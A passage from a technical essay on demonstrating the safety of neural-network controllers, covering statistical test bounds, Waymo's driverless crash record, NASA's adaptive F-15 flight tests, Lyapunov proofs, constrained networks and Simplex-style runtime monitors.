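The third assumption is that the system stays the same, and retraining breaks it. If the new network fails on some input, either the old one fails there too or the two networks give different outputs, so

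p_new ≤ p_old + d

where d is the share of inputs on which they differ. Suppose the old network's record shows that p_old is below one in a million. If the networks differ on one input in a thousand, the formula guarantees only that p_new is below about one in a thousand. Developers cannot take much closer agreement for granted, since copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs.

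Most of the differences may be harmless. To try to show this, developers can run both networks on recorded inputs without knowing the correct outputs, then ask people to judge only the cases where the networks differ. Suppose three million independent inputs yield 3,000 differences, and none of the new outputs is dangerous. By the 3/p rule, fewer than about one difference in 1,000 is dangerous, so retraining adds at most about one in a million to the failure probability. The new network's bound is then about two in a million, at somewhat less than 95% confidence. This takes as many inputs as a fresh series of tests, but people judge only 3,000 outputs instead of three million.

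The method works less well in a closed loop, because the recorded inputs depend on the old network's commands. Once the new network gave a different command, the sensor readings that followed would no longer match the recording.

Software engineers can also carry evidence across changes with a reliability growth model. They record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first and sixth repair. On that trend, the program would meet their flight control target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. The trend is even less dependable for networks, because retraining can add new errors while it removes old ones.

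### Miles without a driver

Driving is a concrete example of this limit, because human drivers provide a benchmark. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat human drivers, using the US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
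|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row uses the 3/p rule again. The middle row requires about 96 failures, because the random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so 96 failures give a margin of error of 1.96/√96, or 20%. The bottom row also allows only a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test-driving alone.

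Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost reached the smallest of the three distances for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The differences it has published between its cars and human drivers imply the following counts.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
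|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | −82% |
| A serious injury or a death | About 3 | About 58 | −95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Even three serious crashes are enough for a useful comparison, because that count is compatible with a true average of at most about 8.8, which would still be 85% below the human figure. The reduction was much larger for injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (15 for Waymo's cars, 404 for human drivers) than for rear-end injury crashes (88 and 169).

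An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the rate of all crashes that people would normally report to the police was 68% lower, at 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The study still depended on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and other companies do not have to disclose comparable figures.

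The record is much weaker for deaths, which Waymo's main comparison combines with serious injuries. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even with no deaths over that distance, the record would fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. With one death, reaching that confidence would take about 435 million miles. The large reduction in injuries makes fewer deaths plausible, but fatal crashes are not a random sample of injury crashes.

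Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles assumes that driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. If they caused 80% fewer, about 580 million miles would have a good chance of showing an improvement. Waymo's total grew by 50 million miles between its last two reports, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). If Waymo adds that much every quarter, it will reach 580 million miles around the beginning of 2028. But it has presumably changed its software many times over the several years it has taken to build up its record, so the miles do not all come from the same system.

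The comparison also covers only the places where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) notes that they use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and the company's human benchmark excludes motorways. Critics cited by Infobae object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The record covers the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and conventional code, so it cannot show how reliable any one of the vehicle's networks is.

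Matching human drivers is also a much easier target than aviation's. At 25 miles per hour, the US road death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving, 270 times aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. The strongest evidence came from carrying passengers on public roads, so Waymo did not have it when it first had to decide whether the cars were safe enough.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

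Evidence from development can reduce the number of tests needed. In ordinary Bayesian analysis, an assessor states beforehand how probable every possible failure rate is, then updates these probabilities with the test results. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn that standard choices of starting probabilities can make the result dangerously optimistic. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief and the calculation uses the worst case for everything left unstated.

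Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most p per use. From the way developers built and verified the network, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than ε, a value below p. The most pessimistic view that fits this belief puts probability θ exactly on ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the network fails the requirement but is as likely as possible to pass the tests. After n tests without failure, the confidence that the network meets the requirement is at least

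θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With p = 10⁻⁴, ε = 10⁻⁵ and θ = 90%, about 8,300 tests bring this to 95%, compared with 30,000 under the 3/p rule. (The two figures of 95% do not mean quite the same thing, since only the Bayesian one is a probability that the network is good enough.)

Most of the saving depends on θ, the initial confidence. If the evidence justified a θ of only 50%, the same 8,300 tests would give 68% confidence, and reaching 95% would take about 32,700 tests. Zhao and colleagues propose deriving θ from formal verification and other work during development, but it is hard to see how an assessor would turn proofs of robustness around a thousand images into 90% confidence about every image a car's camera will capture. They also list as open challenges the assumptions that trials are independent, the network is frozen and the conditions of use stay constant.

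The method is not enough for the aviation target. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour still needs about 830 million hours (95,000 years) of testing to become 95% confident that it is below 10⁻⁹. Strigini (2025) remarks that such formal arguments can show that a claim is outlandish, while a more modest one might be provable.

### Simulating the rare cases more often

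Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs by producing dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. In its simplest form, called importance sampling, the simulator draws situations from a distorted distribution and multiplies each failure by

(real probability of the situation) / (probability in the simulation)

For example, suppose a controller fails whenever a sensor error exceeds five standard deviations, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary simulation needs about 350 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. If the simulator instead draws errors centred on five standard deviations, about half the runs fail, and about 570 runs give the same precision.

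This estimate is accurate only if the assumed distribution is. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than the one used in the simulator, failures are almost ten times as common as estimated, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

The engineers also have to know roughly where the failures are. Suppose the network in this example also fails when the error is below −4.5 standard deviations. The simulator, which concentrates on large positive errors, would practically never try such a case. Its estimate would still be 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, although the true probability is about 13 times as high. Networks are prone to fail in unexpected places, as the ACAS Xu collisions showed. Ordinary random simulation is not directed at any particular region, so with enough runs it would eventually find the second group of failures.

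## What changes if the network keeps learning in operation?

Developers finished training the ACAS Xu and InnoCube networks before they verified or used them, so the weights stay the same unless a fault changes them. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its gains or weights while it controls the plant. Engineers want this mainly because the plant can change. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984, when its wing sweep changed without the required transfer of fuel. The aircraft became less stable than its control system could handle. A controller that adjusted to the new behaviour might have saved it.

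The idea of a controller that keeps adapting in operation is older than neural controllers. Engineers began working on adaptive autopilots in the early 1950s, but Burken, Hanson and colleagues note in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that research declined after the crash of an X-15, an experimental rocket plane.

### NASA's F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested learning controllers on a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small wings in front of the main ones. The first version, Generation 1, used two networks. Engineers trained one in advance, partly on wind-tunnel data, and then kept its weights fixed. It output the aircraft's stability coefficients, which describe, for example, how strongly the nose pitches when the angle of attack changes.

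The other network, called a Dynamic Cell Structure, learned in flight. It kept a set of points, each representing a region of flight conditions, and used the nearest point to produce its output for each input. It received the stored coefficients along with new estimates that another program made from flight data. NASA says its purpose was to map the aerodynamic changes that a failure causes and pass them to the flight controller. For example, if a stored coefficient is −0.5 and the new estimate is −0.3, the controller needs a correction of 0.2.

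The project resumed flights on 6 December 2002, according to the aviation website Skytrailer. AVweb's *"Thinking" Aircraft Passes Test* reports that the system identified the aircraft's stability and control characteristics in flight and stored them.

Generation 2, which first flew in early 2006, no longer estimated coefficients. It compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model of how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the same stick movement. A conventional controller corrected most of the difference, and three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, each added a further correction:

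correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

The inputs b included the pitch error and the angle of attack. Eighty times a second, each weight changed by

Δw = −G · (e · b + L · |e| · w) · Δt

where e is an error signal, G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L keeps the weights from growing too large. These networks had no hidden layers and only 23 weights between them, each with a known role. They were therefore much easier to read than the networks discussed earlier, which turned out to be useful when something went wrong.

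The engineers also limited the learning. They set maximum values for the weights and gave each error signal a dead zone, a range of small errors from which the network did not learn. A separate limiter disconnected the network if its commands moved too far or too fast for too long. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated a network suddenly commanding full nose-up. The simulated aircraft reached about 10.5 g with a simpler limiter and about 2.3 g with the final one.

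### Two simulated failures

The canards normally move with the angle of attack in a way that keeps the aircraft stable. To simulate damage, the engineers multiplied this movement by a smaller number, or by a negative one, which made the canards move the wrong way. Two pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report the ratings for holding a precise position in formation. With a multiplier of −0.5, one pilot's rating worsened from 2 to 3 and returned to 2 with the network on. The other pilot's rating worsened from 1.5 to 4 and improved to 2 with the network on.

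Bosworth later measured the effect of larger multipliers. At a multiplier of −1.5, the control loop could lose about 18% of its gain before becoming unstable with the network off, and about 44% with it on. This is good evidence that learning in flight can make a damaged aircraft more stable.

But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.5, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the rising gain reduced another safety margin and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule received no measurement of these margins, so it would have responded only once oscillations had begun.

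The second failure was a stuck left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force and a good deal of unwanted roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings for the same formation task:

| Left stabilator stuck at | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
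|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | A | 5 on the first flight, 3 on a later one | 3 |
| Its normal position | B | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

In the two cases rated 7, pilot B had a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections come at the wrong moment and keep the aircraft swinging. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the aircraft's unusual roll response mainly to one weight, which fed the roll motion into the pitch command. A larger weight in the roll network would have corrected the response, but the roll errors were all inside the dead zone, so that network learned nothing from them. The engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw in simulator flights of a healthy aircraft.

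Another difficulty was telling how much the network contributed. Pilot A's first two ratings were for the same failure with the network off, and it seemed much milder to him the second time because he had learned to compensate. The conventional controller also handled the failures better than expected.

Burken and colleagues found another cause of the oscillations. One of the network's inputs was the conventional controller's own error correction, which usually had the same sign as the learning signal, so the weight on that input tended to grow in only one direction. A delay of about 0.05 seconds between the computers always left some error, so the weight kept growing until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillation caused more error, which made the weight grow faster.

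An improved version, Generation 2a, removed this input, slowed learning during large commands and made all weights gradually decay. With the stabilator stuck at its normal position, the largest roll-rate error in a series of banked turns fell from about 14 to 7 degrees per second. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, 5 with Generation 2 and 3 with Generation 2a. The pilots gave few ratings and may have benefited from practice, but the smaller errors support their impression.

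The network therefore helped with both failures, but only after the engineers had studied them and redesigned it. Bomben and colleagues concede that this much tuning contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen damage.

### What a stability proof guarantees

According to Burken and colleagues, a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the tracking error and the weights of this kind of controller stay bounded. A much simpler controller shows what such a guarantee is worth. Let x be the distance from the target, let a be the rate at which the plant drifts away by itself, and let k be the controller's gain:

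dx/dt = ax − kx

The plant settles if k is greater than a. Suppose the engineer doesn't know a and lets the gain grow for as long as there is an error:

dk/dt = γx²

The Lyapunov function has to cover both the error and the gain:

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

where k* is any fixed number above a. As the system runs, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x²

This is never positive, so V cannot rise and neither x nor k can grow without limit. It also follows that x approaches zero. Such proofs are attractive for damaged aircraft because the engineer never has to know a or k*.

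The error can grow large first, however. Suppose a is 1 and k is 2, and damage raises a to 5 when x is 0.1. With γ = 1 and time in seconds, x grows to 3.0 in about 1.4 seconds before the gain catches up. If there is a wall at x = 1, the plant hits it even though the proof still holds. With γ = 100, x peaks at only 0.32, which is a strong reason to make the controller learn quickly.

The proof also does not establish the gain's final value. In this example the gain ends at about 8, but if x had been 4 when the damage occurred, it would have ended at 10. V stops falling once x reaches zero, whatever the gain is at that point. Identical aircraft with different histories can therefore end up with different controllers.

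The proof assumes that the plant follows the equation exactly, that *a* stays constant while the gain adapts, and that the controller measures *x* without noise and acts on it at once with as much force as it needs. It also assumes that the control pushes in the expected direction. If damage reversed the control's effect, a higher gain would make things worse. Wen, Callahan and Napolitano (1997), in *Verifying Stability of Dynamic Soft-computing Systems*, warn that the stability of a learning algorithm is quite different from the stability of the system it controls. They add that engineers may fail to find a Lyapunov function even for a stable system.

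### Drift

In practice, the controller receives a measured error y, which includes noise, so the gain follows

dk/dt = γy²

Because y² is never negative, noise can only push the gain up. Suppose γ is 1, with time in seconds, and the mean square of y stays at 0.01. The gain then rises by 0.01 a second, or 36 in an hour, although the plant has not changed. At the faster learning rate of γ = 100, the gain would rise by the same amount in 36 seconds.

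Without a delay, a higher gain would do no harm in this model. But with a delay of 0.05 seconds, about the same as on the F-15, the undamaged plant becomes unstable once k exceeds about 31. The gain takes about 48 minutes to rise from 2 to that level, so a half-hour test flight would end before the problem appeared. Once the plant is unstable, the oscillations increase y², which makes the gain rise even faster.

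A dead zone, in which the controller ignores small errors, reduces the problem. If the noise is normally distributed and the controller ignores errors below 0.3, the gain rises by only about 1 per hour. But the controller then also ignores real errors of that size, as the F-15's roll network did.

Engineers can also let the gain decay:

dk/dt = γy² − σk

With γ = 1 and σ = 0.02, the noise alone keeps the gain at only 0.5, but the undamaged plant needs a gain above 1. The gain therefore falls until the plant begins to move away from its target, and only the larger error stops the fall.

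### Forgetting

Decay also makes a controller lose what it learned from earlier errors. At σ = 0.02, half of a learned gain disappears in 35 seconds unless new errors renew it. The error-related term in the F-15's original learning rule causes less of this loss because it shrinks the weights only while there is an error.

A network can forget without any decay if different situations share weights. Suppose an aircraft needs a correction of 2 at high speed and none at low speed. Its network has two inputs, one that is always 1 and one that is 1 only at high speed and 0 otherwise, so weights of 0 and 2 give the right correction at both speeds. Damage then raises the correction needed at high speed to 4. While the aircraft flies fast, both inputs are 1, so the learning rule raises both weights equally, to 1 and 3. This gives the right correction at high speed, but when the aircraft slows down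 to land, the network gives a correction of 1 instead of 0. Weights of 0 and 4 would have been right at both speeds, but data from high speed alone can't distinguish them from 1 and 3, because both pairs give a correction of 4 there.

On the F-15, Bosworth similarly found that some manoeuvres increased the weight on the angle of attack, while pushing the nose down after a tight turn reduced it again. The Generation 1 network stored different flight conditions at separate points, which should reduce such interference, but it also removed connections that new data no longer supported.

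Good control can itself cause a network to forget what it has learned. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues describe controllers that learn a model of how the plant responds to commands. When the controller is working well, the commands hardly change and the measurements vary mostly because of noise. The learning algorithm then finds no connection between the two, and the model may gradually come to predict that the controls have no effect. Engineers can stop the learning at such times or add small disturbances to the commands, but Jacklin and colleagues say these fixes are very hard to verify.

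### Testing a controller that changes

Jacklin and colleagues explain that, under aviation's software standard, software in service should behave as it did during verification. They also mention the counterargument that a learning program is still deterministic, since it always does the same thing given the same starting weights and inputs. Testers could therefore treat the network and its learning rule together as one fixed program.

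Learning in operation makes the testers' task much larger. The network's output depends on both the input and the current weights, which depend on the whole flight up to that point. Dividing the range of each of the F-15 network's 23 weights into only ten steps gives 10²³ combinations. Most may never occur, but someone would have to show that. Jacklin and colleagues add that a pilot may restart the learning in mid-flight, so testers cannot assume that it always begins under the same conditions.

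NASA's verification plan for the programme dealt mainly with the network that did not learn in flight. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) tells developers to train this network on increasingly complex data until it reaches the smallest error with the fewest weights, and then to freeze it. They should test it on separate data and record the largest error as well as the average. They should also look for unexpected jumps between the wind-tunnel measurements and check that loading the weights into the aircraft does not change them.

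Mackall and colleagues give much less guidance on the learning network, and they say that they do not cover such networks comprehensively. They recommend that testers compare different versions of the network, inspect graphs of its output, test each module of the code, measure how long it takes to adapt and examine the entire boundaries between its regions. They also ask verifiers to check that the Lyapunov function falls everywhere except at the equilibrium. The function in the example above fails this check because it stays constant whenever x is zero. Proofs for adaptive controllers often have this gap, so they show that the weights stay bounded but not that the weights reach the right values.

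Gupta, Guenther and colleagues therefore developed a tool that monitors the network while it learns. It calculates a confidence interval around the network's output from the probability distribution of the weights. In a simulated canard failure, the interval was narrow at first, widened sharply after the failure and narrowed considerably as the network adapted. The tool could warn a pilot that the network has not yet learned to handle the damage. But a narrow interval shows only that the network's output is precise according to the statistical model, not how close the aircraft is to oscillating. In the drift example, the gain could become dangerous while the measured error stayed small.

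### Learning less, or learning on the ground

The simplest alternative is to freeze the weights before release. A fixed network can handle some unexpected conditions, as InnoCube's did with its reaction wheels, but engineers cannot rely on it to handle damage that greatly changes the plant.

Engineers can prepare for foreseeable changes with gain scheduling. They calculate and check separate sets of gains for different speeds, altitudes or configurations, and the flight computer selects the set that fits the current conditions. Jacklin and colleagues recommend learning systems only where nobody can predict the plant's behaviour, and note that gain scheduling has worked well in many aircraft and spacecraft.

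Bounded adaptation lets the network learn within limits that engineers have checked. In the example with a delay of 0.05 seconds, every constant gain between 6 and 25 stabilises the plant for any a from 1 to 5. A controller restricted to this range cannot drift to 31. Engineers also have to limit how fast the gain changes, because a proof for constant gains does not automatically cover rapidly changing ones.

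The limits also restrict how much damage the controller can handle. One of the F-15's pitch weights reached its limit in the stabilator tests, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suspect that a higher limit would have allowed better control. But wider limits do not always help. If a is 20 or more, no constant gain can stabilise the example plant with that delay.

Developers can also collect data in operation, retrain the network on the ground, and test and approve the new version before anyone uses it. Each approved network then stays fixed, and engineers can check whether the new one has lost anything the previous one had learned. But retraining on the ground can't help during the flight on which the damage occurs.

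For that flight, a system could leave learning switched off until it detects damage, so the risk would arise only when the original controller might no longer be adequate. But the system would also have to identify when learning is likely to help. Generation 2 made the aircraft with faulty canards more stable, but pilot B had less trouble with the stuck stabilator when the network was off.

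## Do constraints and monitors preserve the advantages?

NASA limited the weights of its F-15 network and added a separate limiter that could disconnect it. Developers who cannot fully verify a network often use one of these two approaches, either building it so that it cannot learn certain dangerous functions or letting it learn freely and adding a component that can override it. Both approaches remove some of the flexibility that made the network useful.

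### The York criteria

In *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly proposed four safety criteria that set out what such restrictions should achieve, and suggested ways to meet each one.

| Criterion | Meaning | Suggested means |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mapping | The network computes the desired function, or a part of it | Analyse individual neurons and weights |
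| Predictable, repeatable behaviour | Learning does not spoil a response that was already valid | Limit learning, using the results of a hazard analysis |
| Tolerance of faulty inputs | Inputs outside the specified set do not lead to an unsafe state | Detect and suppress such inputs |
| No hazardous outputs | The output stays within a specified set, whatever the input | Bound or monitor the output |

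The first criterion is the hardest to meet because it requires a desired function to compare the network with. Kurd and Kelly therefore accept a network that covers only part of the task, provided that developers have dealt with every hazard in that part. For the last criterion, someone only has to specify which outputs are dangerous. But a fixed set of permitted outputs is a weak safeguard when the danger depends on the situation. For example, full braking is correct when there is an obstacle ahead, but dangerous when the motorway ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.

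Kurd and Kelly also warned that constraints could reduce performance too much. Their example was a network that is allowed to learn during development but not in service. This restriction makes the safety argument easier but removes the network's ability to adapt.

### A network made of rules

*Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN), which is designed to keep some of that ability. It builds on the self-organising map, a set of points that training moves towards where the data lie. In the fuzzy version, each point has a rule that people can read.

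Suppose an engine controller has two rules. If the shaft speed is about 60% of its maximum, the fuel flow should be 0.3 kilograms per second, and if it is about 90%, the flow should be 0.9. A common way to combine fuzzy rules is a weighted average:

output = Σ m_i c_i / Σ m_i

where m_i is the degree to which the input matches rule i, and c_i is that rule's output. A speed of 70% lies a third of the way from 60 to 90, so it matches the first rule to degree 2/3 and the second to degree 1/3. The fuel flow is then 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.9, or 0.5.

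This structure makes some guarantees easy. An average with no negative weights always lies between the smallest and the largest c_i. If the learning program keeps every c_i between 0.2 and 1.0, the fuel flow stays in that range for every input, however long the network learns. Limiting the difference between neighbouring rules also limits how abruptly the output can change. An engineer can check both guarantees by hand, without the verification programs that an ordinary network needs. However, a speed of 40% might match neither rule, and the formula would then divide zero by zero, so designers have to make sure that every possible input matches at least one rule to some minimum degree.

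In the York procedure, experts write down the rules they know, even if these are incomplete or partly wrong. A program converts the rules into a network, and training adjusts them and adds new ones. The developers then extract the rules from the network, look for hazards, and correct the rules by hand or retrain the network with data chosen to address the weak spots. Before release, they decide how far each rule may change. In service, the network can adjust its rules within those limits but cannot add new ones.

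In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) tried this on a simulated jet engine. They say the network can adapt as the engine wears, and that this saves money compared with conventional approaches. Wear suits bounded learning because it is gradual and engineers know roughly how far it can go.

Sudden damage and emergencies are harder. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, later explained where SCANN's fixed limits fail. One of the main hazards in a jet engine is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine. Engineers keep a margin from it, and they also limit the temperature of the turbine blades. The paper gives two sets of objectives:

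| | Normal operation | Avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Surge margin | 6.6% | 1% |
| Turbine blade temperature | 813 °C | 1,730 °C |

A network confined to the normal limits would not provide thrust that might save the aircraft. If it were always allowed to run the engine up to the emergency limits, it could wear out or destroy the engine on an ordinary flight.

Kurd and colleagues also concede that safety engineers cannot practically work out such detailed bounds for controllers with several inputs. If each input has five fuzzy ranges, such as "low" or "very high", two inputs give 25 combinations and five give 3,125, and each combination may need its own rule and limits.

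They propose changing the limits in flight. One program would rank the current risks, another would search for suitable controller settings, and a detailed engine model would predict whether each candidate was safe. This would restore much of the adaptability that the fixed limits removed. But the safety argument would then depend on the engine model and the search, and the authors acknowledge that errors in the model could make the danger worse. Installing new limits while the engine is running could also make the controller's output jump. The limits in the original SCANN are easier to trust because they are fixed.

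### Monotone, smooth and readable networks

Other restrictions do not require the designers to write any rules. The output of a monotone network never falls when a chosen input rises. Designers of a braking controller, for example, might require the car to brake at least as hard when it is going faster or the obstacle is closer. They can ensure this by using the speed and the negative of the distance as inputs and allowing no negative weights. Each neuron's weighted sum then never falls when its inputs rise, and neither does the network's output, because the usual activation functions never decrease.

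Some properties are almost trivial to verify if the network is constrained so that braking never weakens as speed rises or as the obstacle gets closer. Suppose the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more whenever its speed is at least 20 m/s and the obstacle is at most 40 m away. Braking in that range is weakest at 20 m/s and 40 m, so one test at that point is enough to verify the property. The same test on an ordinary network would provide little evidence about the rest of the range.

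Many useful functions are not monotone, however. As the angle to another aircraft goes from far left through straight ahead to far right, a collision-avoidance system may have to advise no turn, then a right turn, then a left turn, then no turn again. The method can be too restrictive even for monotone tasks. If all the neurons are ReLUs and no weight is negative, the output's slope can never decrease as the input grows. Such a network cannot match a response that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1 until the input reaches 2. Its output at an input of 1 is at most the average of its outputs at 0 and 2, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 somewhere, however many neurons it has. S-shaped activation functions remove this particular problem.

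A Lipschitz limit instead restricts how steeply the output can change as the input changes. For example, suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and has to stop for anyone within two metres. If its speed command can change by at most 1 metre per second for each metre of distance, it has to start slowing down when the person is 3.5 metres away. With a limit of 75, it could keep its full speed until 2.02 metres, but a small error in the measured distance could then determine whether it moves or stops.

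The measured loss of accuracy in image recognition is considerable. On undisturbed CIFAR-10 images, the Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues made about 15 times as many errors as the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, though the models also differ in other ways. The loss could be much smaller for a controller with few inputs and a naturally smooth task.

Developers can also distil the network into a decision tree by training the tree to imitate it. A tree applies one simple test after another, such as whether the distance is below 30 metres, until it reaches an answer, and reviewers can read each path as a rule. But trees that test one quantity at a time represent relations between quantities awkwardly. A single neuron can represent "brake if the distance in metres is less than twice the speed in metres per second", but a tree has to approximate this sloping boundary with a staircase.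 With ten steps between 0 and 20 metres per second, the boundary is off by up to 4 metres.

The ACAS Xu developers met this difficulty on a larger scale. Even decision trees of 100 megabytes copied the original table less accurately than a much smaller network did. These trees imitated the table rather than a network, but a tree that imitated the network would have had to copy much the same boundaries. The trees were also hardly readable, since a tree of that size contains a million questions even if each one takes up 100 bytes.

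A smaller tree can still summarize the network, as can rules that a program extracts from the network's weights or responses. Such a summary is little use in a safety case unless it matches the network on every input that matters for safety. If the two agree on 98% of inputs, the dangerous responses may all be in the other 2%. Developers could install the rules in place of the network so that reviewers read the actual controller, but it would then perform only as well as the rules.

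### The safety bag and Simplex

An external monitor leaves the network unrestricted most of the time. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, describes one called a "safety bag", which keeps the system from entering an unsafe state. The safety bag is meant to protect against undetected mistakes in the specification and the program. It needs its own, simpler specification, or it could repeat the same mistakes.

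Stopping the system is not always safe, so engineers often add a backup. In the Simplex arrangement (unrelated to the simplex algorithm), the plant normally runs under an untrusted controller, meaning one that has not been verified to the level that the consequences of a failure require. A monitor checks the plant's state and switches control to a simple, verified controller while the plant can still recover.

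The safety argument starts from a set R of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the plant safe indefinitely without leaving R. At each check, the monitor applies this rule:

the network may stay in control only if no command it could give would take the plant out of R before the next check

If the plant starts in R, it is still in R at the next check, either because the network could not have taken it out or because the backup kept it in. The same holds at every later check. The great attraction of Simplex is that developers can retrain the network, enlarge it or let it learn in service without repeating this proof, because the proof does not depend on the network's weights. They still have to prove properties of the monitor, the backup and the plant, but the monitor and backup can be small conventional programs.

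### When a car has to brake

The proof is only as good as its assumptions about the plant. Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup needs 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes, which then slow the car by 5 m/s². The car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

so the monitor must intervene before the distance falls below 50 metres. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres. A monitor that still waits until 50 metres will let the car hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, although every line of its program is correct.

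Other assumptions matter as much.

| Conditions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Constant speed during the delay, braking at 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| Braking at only 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| The network accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 m |
| The delay is 1.5 seconds | 70 m |
| All three changes together | 108 m |

The longer delay is realistic, since Uber's software in Tempe suppressed braking for a whole second.

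Designers can set the monitor for the worst conditions they expect, but it will then also limit the car's speed more than necessary in good conditions. Suppose the car's sensors have a range of 50 metres. A monitor set for braking at 5 m/s² can allow 20 metres per second. At 4 m/s², the limit falls to about 18 metres per second, and at 2 m/s², for a very slippery road, to about 13. The monitor could allow higher speeds on dry roads if it could measure the grip, but the safety case would then have to cover that measurement.

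Some safety-critical quantities cannot be measured directly. An aircraft has no sensor for an engine's distance from surge, so the control system infers it from other measurements, and engineers add extra margin because the inference is uncertain. This margin reduces efficiency whether or not a neural network controls the engine.

### Correcting commands gradually

A control barrier function lets the monitor correct the network's command instead of switching it off. It is a formula h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy

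dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number chosen by the designer. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

For the car, ignoring the delay, a suitable function is

h = d − v² / (2b)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the braking the car can achieve. The distance shrinks at the rate v, so if u is the car's acceleration, h changes at the rate −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

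u ≤ −b + αbh / v

With b = 5, α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the obstacle | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 10 m/s², so no restriction in practice |
| 60 m | 0 |
| 50 m | −2.5 m/s² |
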